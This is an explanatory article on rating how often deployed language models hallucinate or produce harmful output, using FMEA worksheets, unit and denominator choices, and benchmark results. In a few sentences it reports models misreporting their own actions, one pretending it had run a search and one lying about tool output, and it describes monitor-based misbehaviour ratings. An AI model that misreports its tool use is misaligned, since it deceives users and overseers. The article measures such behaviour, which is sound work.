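# Estimating how often deployed language models hallucinate or produce harmful output

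## What is an occurrence rating, and what is it a rating of?

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out in advance how a product or process might fail, and which failures deserve attention first. A team lists the ways each part or step could go wrong, called failure modes, and records their causes and consequences on a worksheet. The team then rates each entry, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. The US military issued a written procedure in November 1949, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*. The Apollo programme used the technique in the 1960s, and the car industry also adopted it. When the team also ranks failures by likelihood and consequence, the method is often called FMECA, where the C stands for criticality.

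Engineers and clinicians have started filling in the same worksheets for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Severity and detection ratings carry over fairly well, but occurrence is harder to rate because it depends on how often the model fails, and there is no single number to look up.

### One row of a worksheet

Take a company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. One thing that could go wrong is that the chatbot makes up a refund policy. A worksheet row for that failure might look like this, with the two filled-in ratings invented for illustration:

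| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer customers' questions about fares and refunds |
| Failure mode | States a refund rule that the company does not have |
| Effect | Customer spends money relying on the rule; company pays or is sued |
| Severity | 6 |
| Cause | Refund page missing from the documents supplied to the model |
| Occurrence | ? |
| Current controls | Staff read a sample of chats every week |
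| Detection | 8 |

Severity measures how bad the effect is, from 1 for insignificant to 10 for catastrophic on the scale in *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality. Occurrence is how often the team expects the listed cause to produce the failure. Detection is rated by how likely the current controls are to catch the problem in time, with higher ratings for lower likelihoods, so a 10 means that they almost certainly won't.

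Many teams multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number and address the highest numbers first. In the row above, severity times detection is 48, so the product could be anything from 48 to 480 depending on the missing occurrence rating. As Renu (2025) notes in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, a known weakness of this ranking is that a grave failure with low occurrence and detection scores can rank below a trivial one that happens all the time. A bad guess at occurrence can therefore place the most important row too low on the list.

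This failure does happen in practice. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. That chatbot predates the public release of ChatGPT and may well have worked differently from today's, but the worksheet row would be the same. Invented answers that sound like policy were still costing businesses money in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

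One decided case helps a team rate severity but is almost no help in rating occurrence, because nobody outside the airline knows how many customers asked the same question and got the right answer.

### A rating made for parts

For a manufactured part, occurrence generally means the share of items that will fail in a given way over the product's design life. Quality-One's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* (1997, revised 2002), a reference card, counts failures per thousand vehicles or items, on a scale from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

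FMEA practitioners have argued over whether the rating belongs to the failure mode or to its cause. Most standards attach it to the cause, according to Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, an article for working engineers. Rating each cause helps a team decide what to fix first. A brake cable, for example, can break because someone chose a metal that corrodes or because the cable is too thin, and the team can start with the likelier cause. Likewise, the chatbot might invent a refund rule because the refund page is missing, because the page is out of date, or because the customer's question assumes a rule that doesn't exist. Each cause gets its own row and its own occurrence rating.

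A reader of the article asked whether the rating should be 10 if someone has specified the wrong material, since the part is then bound to fail. Carl Carlson, who answers readers' questions there, replied that the team is rating the chance that the cause and the failure will both occur at some point in the design life, not the chance of failure once the cause is present. This distinction matters for language models because testers often create the cause on purpose and then measure how often failure follows.

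Another reader argued similarly that occurrence should always be 10 for software, because a bug on a given path through the program produces the same error every time. Carlson disagreed on the same grounds, and had seen both high and low ratings for software. But the reader had a point. NASA says in its guidance on software FMEA that software doesn't wear out; it either works or is already broken without anyone knowing. Failures are often set off by an unexpected path through the program, under conditions that nobody thought of.

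A language model doesn't wear out, and every copy of it is the same file. It makes sense to count failures per thousand steering pumps because each pump has its own flaws and history of use. But if a model handles refund questions badly, every copy does, so counting failed copies isn't meaningful, and only the questions people ask the model vary.

Safety engineers already use a better-suited measure for software that acts only when called on: the probability of failure on demand. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes a model in which each call has the same probability of failure throughout the product's service life, however many calls there are. For a chatbot, this assumption is reasonable only while the mix of questions stays the same. If a week of cancelled flights brings many more refund questions, the probability of failure changes even though nobody has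 changed the software.

The UK Ministry of Defence warns that FMECA provides no model for quantifying a system's reliability, so anyone who wants the probability of an event has to get it by other means. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to hospital discharge summaries written by an open language model, GPT-OSS 120B. A panel of eight experts developed a framework with 14 failure modes and five-point scales for the three ratings. Reviewers then applied it to 36 summaries and reached good agreement on severity and detectability, both of which they could judge from a single summary. How often a failure happens is harder to rate because it requires a count over many summaries, and these 36 came from just four patients.

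### How a model picks its words

Ordinary software at least gives the same output for the same input. A language model often doesn't, because of the way it produces text.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process until the reply is finished.

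Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of choosing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. At zero, where the formula would divide by nothing, the program simply takes the token with the highest score. Suppose the chatbot has written "You can claim a refund within" and only three continuations are in play, with made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0:

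| Next token | Score | $T=0$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 90 | 1 | 0% | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 14 | 0 | 0% | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most probable answer more often, which improves accuracy only if that answer is right. If the company's real limit is 30 days, the chatbot is wrong about a third of the time at temperature 1 and never at zero. If the real limit is 90 days, it is wrong about three times in four at temperature 1 and every time at zero. The probabilities measure how likely a continuation is given the model's training, and a model can assign a high probability to a guess, as Gumaan (2025) notes in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

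### What counts as failing

A hallucination is output, such as an invented refund rule, that states as fact something false or something its source material does not support. The definition has two parts because a reply can be wrong about the world or unfaithful to a document that someone supplied.

A reply can be faithful to its source without being true, and the reverse can also happen. If the company's refund page is out of date and the chatbot repeats it accurately, the reply is faithful but false. If someone asks for a summary of an article about Paris and the model adds a correct fact that the article doesn't mention, the summary is true but unfaithful.

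Gumaan splits the failures differently, by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source doesn't contain, such as the claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest. In Gumaan's wording, an addition counts only if no accessible source can verify it, but the formula that follows drops that condition and counts anything that the source doesn't entail. The correct extra fact about Paris is a hallucination under the formula but not under the wording, so two careful people working from the same page could report different rates.

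Other studies define hallucination differently. The survey *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) told its respondents that a system hallucinates when it makes "false, misleading, or inaccurate claims as if they were facts", with no mention of a source document. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, a study of chatbots answering heart-failure patients, used a much narrower definition. Its reviewers checked 432 replies, mainly against a named 2022 clinical guideline, and ignored errors that were not clinically meaningful. Other reviewers could apply the same rule, which will give a lower rate than counting every error.

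Harmful output is output that breaks a stated policy on content or conduct, so what counts as harmful depends on the policy. An explicit love scene may be acceptable on a service for adult fiction but a serious failure in a homework helper. If a company changes its policy, its rate of harmful output can change even if the model and users stay the same.

### The rate as a formula

Suppose $D$ is the prompt distribution, meaning the mix of inputs that the model receives. $M$ is the model and $s$ stands for the settings it runs under. Write $h(x,y)$ for an indicator that equals 1 if output $y$ is a failure in reply to prompt $x$, and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is then

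$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x,\,s)}\big[\,h(x,y)\,\big]$$

Suppose a prompt is drawn from $D$, the model answers it under settings $s$, and the answer is marked 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is the average mark over all the prompts and answers that could come up. Gumaan defines "hallucination risk" in nearly the same way, but with a single output for each prompt. The definition here also averages over answers because sampling can give the same prompt a good answer one time and a bad one the next. In practice, a tester estimates the rate by taking a finite number of draws and dividing the failures by the total.

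All four ingredients can change the rate. Suppose a model invents a policy in 5% of its replies to refund questions and never does so otherwise. On a website where 2% of questions concern refunds, the rate is 0.1% of replies. On a refund helpline where 40% do, the same model has a rate of 2%. A brand name isn't enough to identify $M$, because companies replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The settings include the temperature, the operator's standing instructions, and any documents or tools the model can use. And $h$ includes the person or system that grades the replies, because a lenient grader gives a lower rate than a strict one.

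*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports a number with all four attached. In 35.2 of every 100,000 sampled replies, GPT-5.4, a model since replaced, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The prompts came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, excluding business customers on the Enterprise plan and conversations with attached files. The model ran as it did in the live product. Another model marked the replies, following instructions the researchers had frozen beforehand. Williams and colleagues say that their rates refer to the output of this measuring procedure, which may be imperfect, and that they best represent this filtered traffic.

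The formula also shows what to enter in the empty cell of the chatbot row, which covers one cause, a missing refund page. Suppose a tester removes the page and the model invents a rule in 30% of replies. That 30% is the chance of failure given the cause, which Carlson warned against entering. If the page is missing in 1% of real exchanges, the rate for the worksheet is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%.

Evidence for such a rate comes from four sources, which differ most in whose prompts they use. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, so $D$ is whatever its makers chose to include. In a red-team test, people or programs try to make the model fail, which finds failures quickly but uses prompts that few customers would send. Production logs, the stored records of real conversations, come closest to the mix of prompts the deployed model receives, except for what privacy rules and filters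 remove. User reports are complaints and claims from customers, and they cover only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

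## What counts as one failure, and out of how many chances?

The failure rate in the formula gives each reply a mark of 0 or 1. But a reply can contain several statements and a customer can receive many replies, so two people can count the same outputs differently. Suppose a company checks a month of chats from its refund chatbot (the numbers are invented):

| Unit | Total | With at least one false statement | Rate |
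|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 7,000 | 56 | 0.8% |
| Reply | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Conversation | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| User | 100 | 20 | 20% |

A claim is a single checkable statement, such as "refunds take ten days". All four rates are correct, even though the largest is 25 times the smallest. An engineer who copies one into a worksheet without its unit could be off by several ranks.

### Claims and replies

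OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives factuality results in two of these units: the share of claims with any error, minor or major, and the share of replies with at least one major error. Researchers used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. Another model, also with web access, then looked for errors in the replies.

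OpenAI also gave the average number of correct claims per reply, so the total number of claims can be calculated. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. Those figures date from August 2025 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

| Model | Claims with any error | Replies with a major error | Claims per reply | Replies with any error, if errors were independent |
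|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.5 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.8 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 66% |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If each claim has probability $p$ of being wrong, and one error makes another no more likely, then a reply with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability

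$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For gpt-5-thinking this gives 29%, about six times the measured 4.8%. The measured figure is lower because it leaves out replies whose only errors are minor, and because errors cluster. A model that misreads a question or relies on an inaccurate web page may get five claims wrong in one reply, but they count as a single failed reply.

OpenAI didn't publish how much each reason contributes, but most of the errors were probably minor. At these rates, 100 replies from gpt-5-thinking contain about 34 wrong claims. If all 34 were major, they would have to fit into about five replies, and nearly every claim in those replies would be wrong.

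The choice of unit can change which model looks better. Per claim, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but more of o3's replies contained a major error. Its replies also averaged about one more claim each, which created more chances for error.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported the same two measures for GPT-5.2. Marina Lyubimova, writing on the website Aigazine, gives the results as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of replies. The second figure is close to the one in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), which reported that 93.9% of answers had no errors when the model could search, meaning 6.1% had at least one.

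This time the formula fits well. With $p = 0.008$, it gives 5.5% for seven claims per reply and 6.2% for eight, close to the reported 5.8%. That doesn't show that the errors were independent, because the reply figure still leaves out minor errors. Seven claims per reply is about the minimum. Every bad reply contains at least one wrong claim, so 100 replies must contain at least 5.8 wrong claims on average, which at 0.8% per claim takes about 725 claims. If some of the errors were minor, or if several fell in the same reply, the replies must have contained more claims than that.

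Lyubimova also lists GPT-5 Thinking, at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of replies. In August the figures under that name were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate per claim fell by three quarters while the rate per reply rose by half. OpenAI says that it tests the latest versions of older models, whose scores may vary slightly from those at launch, but these changes are much larger. The prompts, the grader or the method of splitting replies into claims had probably changed too. Comparisons within one set of results are safer, and in the December set GPT-5.2 had lower rates than GPT-5 both per claim and per reply.

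Units also get lost when other people repeat a figure. techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable story, calls the 5.8% the model's "hallucination rate" without saying what it is a share of. OpenAI had used the same phrase in August for the share of claims. Someone who compared the two numbers would think the newer model was worse, with a rate of 5.8% rather than 4.5%.

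A model can make fewer errors per claim and still give almost as many replies that contain an error, if it makes more claims per reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, about a quarter more claims per reply would be enough to cancel nearly all of the gain. The gap was smaller for the previous model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors.

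### Conversations and users

Published rates per conversation or per user are harder to find, but a rate per turn (one user message and the model's reply) does set limits on them. If a share $p$ of turns fail and every conversation has $n$ turns, the share $P$ of conversations with at least one failure satisfies

$$p \le P \le np$$

$P$ is lowest when every conversation that fails at all fails at every turn, and highest when no conversation fails more than once.

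OpenAI estimated that a grader would mark about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns as potentially breaking its harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model. If each conversation had ten turns, between 0.056% and 0.56% of conversations would contain at least one marked turn. If each user sent 300 messages a year, between 0.056% and 17% of users would get at least one marked turn that year.

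Where the share of users affected falls in that range depends on who triggers the failure. People who want abusive text tend to ask for it repeatedly, so a few users probably account for most harassment failures, which would put the share near the bottom. Any customer can trigger an invented refund rule with an ordinary question, so the share for that failure is nearer the top.

Testers also have to decide which of a model's replies to score. OpenAI's standard safety tests check only the last reply in a conversation, so they miss a bad reply followed by a good one. In its simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, OpenAI scores every reply. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that August's ChatGPT models, reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the self-harm conversations complied with policy. About one reply in ten broke policy, but the share of conversations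 with at least one violation depends on how the violations were spread. If each conversation had ten replies, that share could be anything from 10% to 99%. These conversations are also deliberately difficult, so neither the rate per reply nor the rate per conversation describes ordinary use.

### One error or ten

A rate per reply or per conversation doesn't distinguish one error from several. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both how often a system makes errors and how wide a range of errors it makes. They tested legal agents, mostly on questions from Chinese legal benchmarks and exams. These agents are models that work through a problem in several steps and use tools such as a search engine. A grading model read each run from start to finish and marked which of 27 types of hallucination appeared in it. The types include errors about the law, such as citing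 a statute that doesn't exist, and errors in the process, such as misreading a search result.

Let $h_{r,s}$ be 1 if run $r$ contains type $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ runs, hallucination frequency is

$$HF = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\Big(\sum_s h_{r,s} \ge 1\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Hallucination density divides the number of types found in a run by the number $K_r$ that could apply to it, then averages over runs:

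$$HD = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_s h_{r,s}}{K_r}$$

Suppose 20 error types could apply. A run with one of them and a run with ten both add 1 to the frequency count, but their densities are 0.05 and 0.5. (Zhou and colleagues calculate density separately for legal and process errors.) Density still counts each type only once per run, so an agent that invents ten statutes scores the same as an agent that invents one.

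The 18 systems hallucinated in 89% to 99% of runs, so frequency barely separated them. GPT-5.4 had a frequency of 90.9% under both LawThinker and ReAct, two frameworks for organising an agent's steps, but its density of process errors was 0.172 under LawThinker and 0.242 under ReAct. The frequencies are so high partly because Zhou and colleagues kept a closed-ended question only if six other models had all failed it on all four attempts. A law firm therefore shouldn't expect its own agent to hallucinate in nine runs out of ten.

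A worksheet row needs only the share of runs that contain that row's type of failure, which is simpler than either measure. Adding the rows would overstate the share of runs with any failure, because one run can appear in several rows.

### Two kinds of average

Rates also depend on how the tester averages them. A micro average pools all the outputs, such as claims, and counts each one equally. A macro average calculates a rate for each group of outputs, such as the claims in one reply, and then averages those rates, so each group counts equally. If one reply contains a single false claim and another contains 19 true claims, the micro average error rate is 5% and the macro average is 50%.

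Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds of rate in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They asked three models to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. A code counted as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US release, which left little room for argument about what was a failure. The micro rate was the hallucinated share of all the codes a model wrote, including repeats. The macro rate counted each distinct code only once.

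When the models had to find the phrases and their positions without help, the results were:

| Model | Micro rate | Macro rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Opus look almost equal on the first measure and far apart on the second. Born and colleagues found that a few invented codes came up often, while many others came up only a few times each. Many real codes were also rare, but on average the models used real codes more often than invented ones. For Sonnet, the two rates imply that a typical real code appeared about five times as often as a typical invented one.

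The share of distinct codes that are invalid is easy to confuse with the share of all codes that are invalid. Born and colleagues write in their introduction that 20–55% of "generated codes" were invalid, which matches the range for distinct codes. Of all the codes the models wrote without a retrieval system to supply candidates, 11–19% were invalid.

The micro rate is usually the right one for an occurrence rating, because a hospital wants to know how often a wrong code ends up in a record. The macro rate is more useful for planning repairs. If a few invented codes account for many of the errors, blocking those codes will help a lot, but if the errors are spread across many different invented codes, every code needs to be checked against the catalogue.

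### How bad, and according to whom

A failure rate depends on the threshold for a failure as much as on the unit. In 2025, OpenAI's figure for replies counted only major errors. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting replies with "at least one factual error" and had also switched to prompts chosen to be difficult. The two figures can't be compared to find a trend, even though both are percentages of replies.

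A low threshold can also make two models look different when their serious failures are equally common. OpenAI replayed parts of its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. A monitoring model then rated how far each had strayed from what it should have done, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, but nearly all of the misbehaviour had low severity. At level 3 the rate was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

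The worksheet has a separate column for severity, so the occurrence rating should count only failures about as bad as the one the row describes. If a row gives a severity of 6 to a customer losing money, its occurrence rate shouldn't include misspelt street names.

Graders disagree about where these lines fall. When people checked the claims that OpenAI's grader had extracted from GPT-5's replies, they agreed with it 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right about errors that people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but 25% disagreement is high when the rate being measured is 4.5%. The grader also picks out the claims, so it affects both the number of failures and the number of chances.

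Disagreement is greatest near a threshold. OpenAI repeatedly ran its monitor on 63 coding transcripts that its staff considered borderline cases of level 3. The monitor rated them level 3 or higher 69% of the time and level 2 or higher 98% of the time.

A grader can also apply the wrong rule. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on OpenAI's test for hateful content, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

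Some published rates don't state what unit they count. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive "1.6% of the time" in real traffic, for example by lying about what a tool had returned. If that means 1.6% of replies, a user has up to a 16% chance of getting a deceptive reply in a ten-turn conversation, but if it means 1.6% of conversations, the chance is 1.6%.

### What a stated rate must specify

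- What counts as a failure, including the least serious case that counts.
- The unit (claim, turn, conversation or user), and whether several failures within one unit count once or separately.
- How many units the tester checked, and which ones they left out, such as questions the model declined to answer.
- Whether the average pools all outputs or gives each group equal weight.
- Who or what graded the outputs, under which instructions, and how often people agreed.
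- The source of the prompts, the model version and its settings.

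## How much do hallucination rates depend on the task?

The same family of models can have a hallucination rate of about 1% on one benchmark and almost 90% on another. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got as few as 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics. On the paper's own benchmark, also called HalluHard, 87% of the claims GPT-5-thinking made in answer to research questions failed. Those questions were more obscure, and a claim passed only if the model cited a real source that supported it.

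An engineer who looks up a model's hallucination rate could find either kind of number. To use it, the engineer needs to know what the model had to do, how the testers chose the questions, and what they divided the failures by.

### What the benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks test recall by asking questions that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or web search. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short questions that each have one indisputable answer. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has harder questions from fields such as law, health and software.

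An engineer can learn little from recall tests about a product that can search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with web search. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers are faulty.

Other benchmarks test whether a model sticks to the text it is given. Vectara, a software company, gives each model a set of articles to summarise. A detector program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, according to Dev.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*.

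Rates on this task are fairly low because the model doesn't need to know anything about the subject. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken from Vectara's July 2026 update. These rates depend heavily on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* says Vectara's researchers built a second grader, which uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations, because existing detectors have limitations.

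HalluHard tests long answers in specialist fields. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Another model adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A grading model then looks for the source, reads it, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For code, where citations are rare, it checks whole replies for invented packages and functions. These are some of the results, for models that their makers have since replaced:

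| Model | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Code (replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Web search cut Opus's hallucination rate by about two thirds in research and medicine but didn't help with code. For GPT-5.2, web search halved the rate for code but didn't help with law. A team that lists web search as a control on its worksheet therefore can't assume it works equally well for every task.

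These rates count a true claim as a failure if its citation doesn't support it, so they aren't rates of false statements. Without search, 39% of Opus's claims on research questions had a bad reference, and 84% weren't supported by the source. With search, the figures were 7% and 30%. In a check of about 120 claims, the grader agreed with two human annotators on 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim.

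Fan and colleagues also publish an average over the four fields, which is 30.2% for Opus with search. This average mixes claims with replies, so it is not a rate per claim or per reply, and the separate columns are more useful to an engineer.

The effect of a longer conversation also depended on the task. In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply appeared again later. In coding conversations the rate fell, apparently because users' requests usually narrow from building a program to fixing one function.

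### Wrong out of what?

A model that can decline to answer has at least three error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for two models of that time. The last two rows below are calculated from its figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
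| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answer about the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini almost never declines to answer. Its error rate is 1.4 times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini as a share of questions attempted, and almost three times as high with either of the other denominators.

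A company that wants to know how often its customers will receive a wrong answer needs the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. A customer deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model answers wrongly. Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly show how often a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, when it doesn't have the right answer.

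OpenAI calls the share of all questions the error rate, and treats it as the rate of hallucination. Artificial Analysis uses the questions not answered correctly. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, if a model gives $i$ incorrect answers and $p$ partly correct ones, and abstains on $a$ questions, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

HalluHard divides by the number of claims its grader could check. This is similar to dividing by attempts, because a model that writes less has fewer claims to check. Vectara's unit is the summary, and it reports separately how often a model writes one when asked.

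Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, so two models can have very different rates when their answers are about equally unreliable. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of all questions and Haiku on 22%. But Haiku answered far fewer questions, and leaving aside partly correct answers, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

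People also mix up the denominators when they repeat the figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Both figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

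Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In November 2025 the best score on the original version was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so standings go out of date within months.

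The page has enough data to calculate the other rates for two of the leading models. An asterisk marks each calculated figure, and the calculation for Gemini does not account for rounding.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 5%* | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22%* | 69%* |

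Fable has the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it guesses far more often than Gemini 4 Argon on questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

The effort setting also matters. Voss reports a rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon on this benchmark without giving the setting, while Artificial Analysis lists 11% for the high setting.

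### How testers choose the questions

Comparisons between professions are harder to interpret than comparisons between models, because each study uses its own questions, unit and definition of failure.

In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. Some vendors had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on at least one in six queries, according to *AI on Trial*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. An earlier study by the same team had found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose chatbots on legal queries. The 2025 question set included bar exam questions and questions about changes in the law. These are good at exposing errors, but law firm staff may spend much of their time on easier searches.

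*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) takes its coding questions from comments that programmers left while reviewing each other's changes to open-source projects. A model rephrased the comments as questions and picked out those that someone might ask a coding assistant. The researchers checked its choices and kept the first five suitable questions for each of three programming languages. They didn't select for difficulty, but the questions were demanding because most required working out how a particular project's code behaves.

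On average, the 20 models, most of them from 2025, gave answers containing a hallucination to 58.3% of the questions. There were only 15 questions, so each one moves a model's rate by almost seven percentage points. Mohammed and colleagues ran each question three times and describe the 58.3% both as a share of responses and as a share of questions. These could differ a lot. For example, a model that hallucinates in one of the three runs on every question has a hallucination in 33% of its responses, but 100% of its questions have at least one response with a hallucination.

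Saturn, a company that sells AI software to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about consumer finance matters such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, five times each. The 17 current models failed 57% of the time on average, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The failure rate was 46% on the easiest questions and 88% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures, so the average depends on how many hard questions Saturn included.

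An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Of the failures, 55.5% were incomplete answers and only 6.1% involved a fabricated rule. If Saturn gave each failure one label, fabricated rules appeared in about 3.5% of all answers. Even if every failure that wasn't labeled incomplete contained a false statement, only about 25% of all answers would contain one. For a worksheet row about invented rules, the relevant figure is 3.5%, and using the headline failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 16. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general chatbots.

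Researchers at Deakin University tested how often ChatGPT invents references by having it write six literature reviews about three psychiatric conditions. They chose conditions that differ in how much research exists, from heavily studied depression to less studied body dysmorphic disorder. Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated (20%), 64 were real but contained an error such as a wrong date or page number, and 77 were correct. Mallett's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (2025) reports these numbers, but its title counts the 64 references with errors as fabrications. The two kinds of error should be reported separately, with different severities, because a nonexistent paper can discredit the whole review, while a wrong page number is a nuisance.

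### Why rare facts cause more errors

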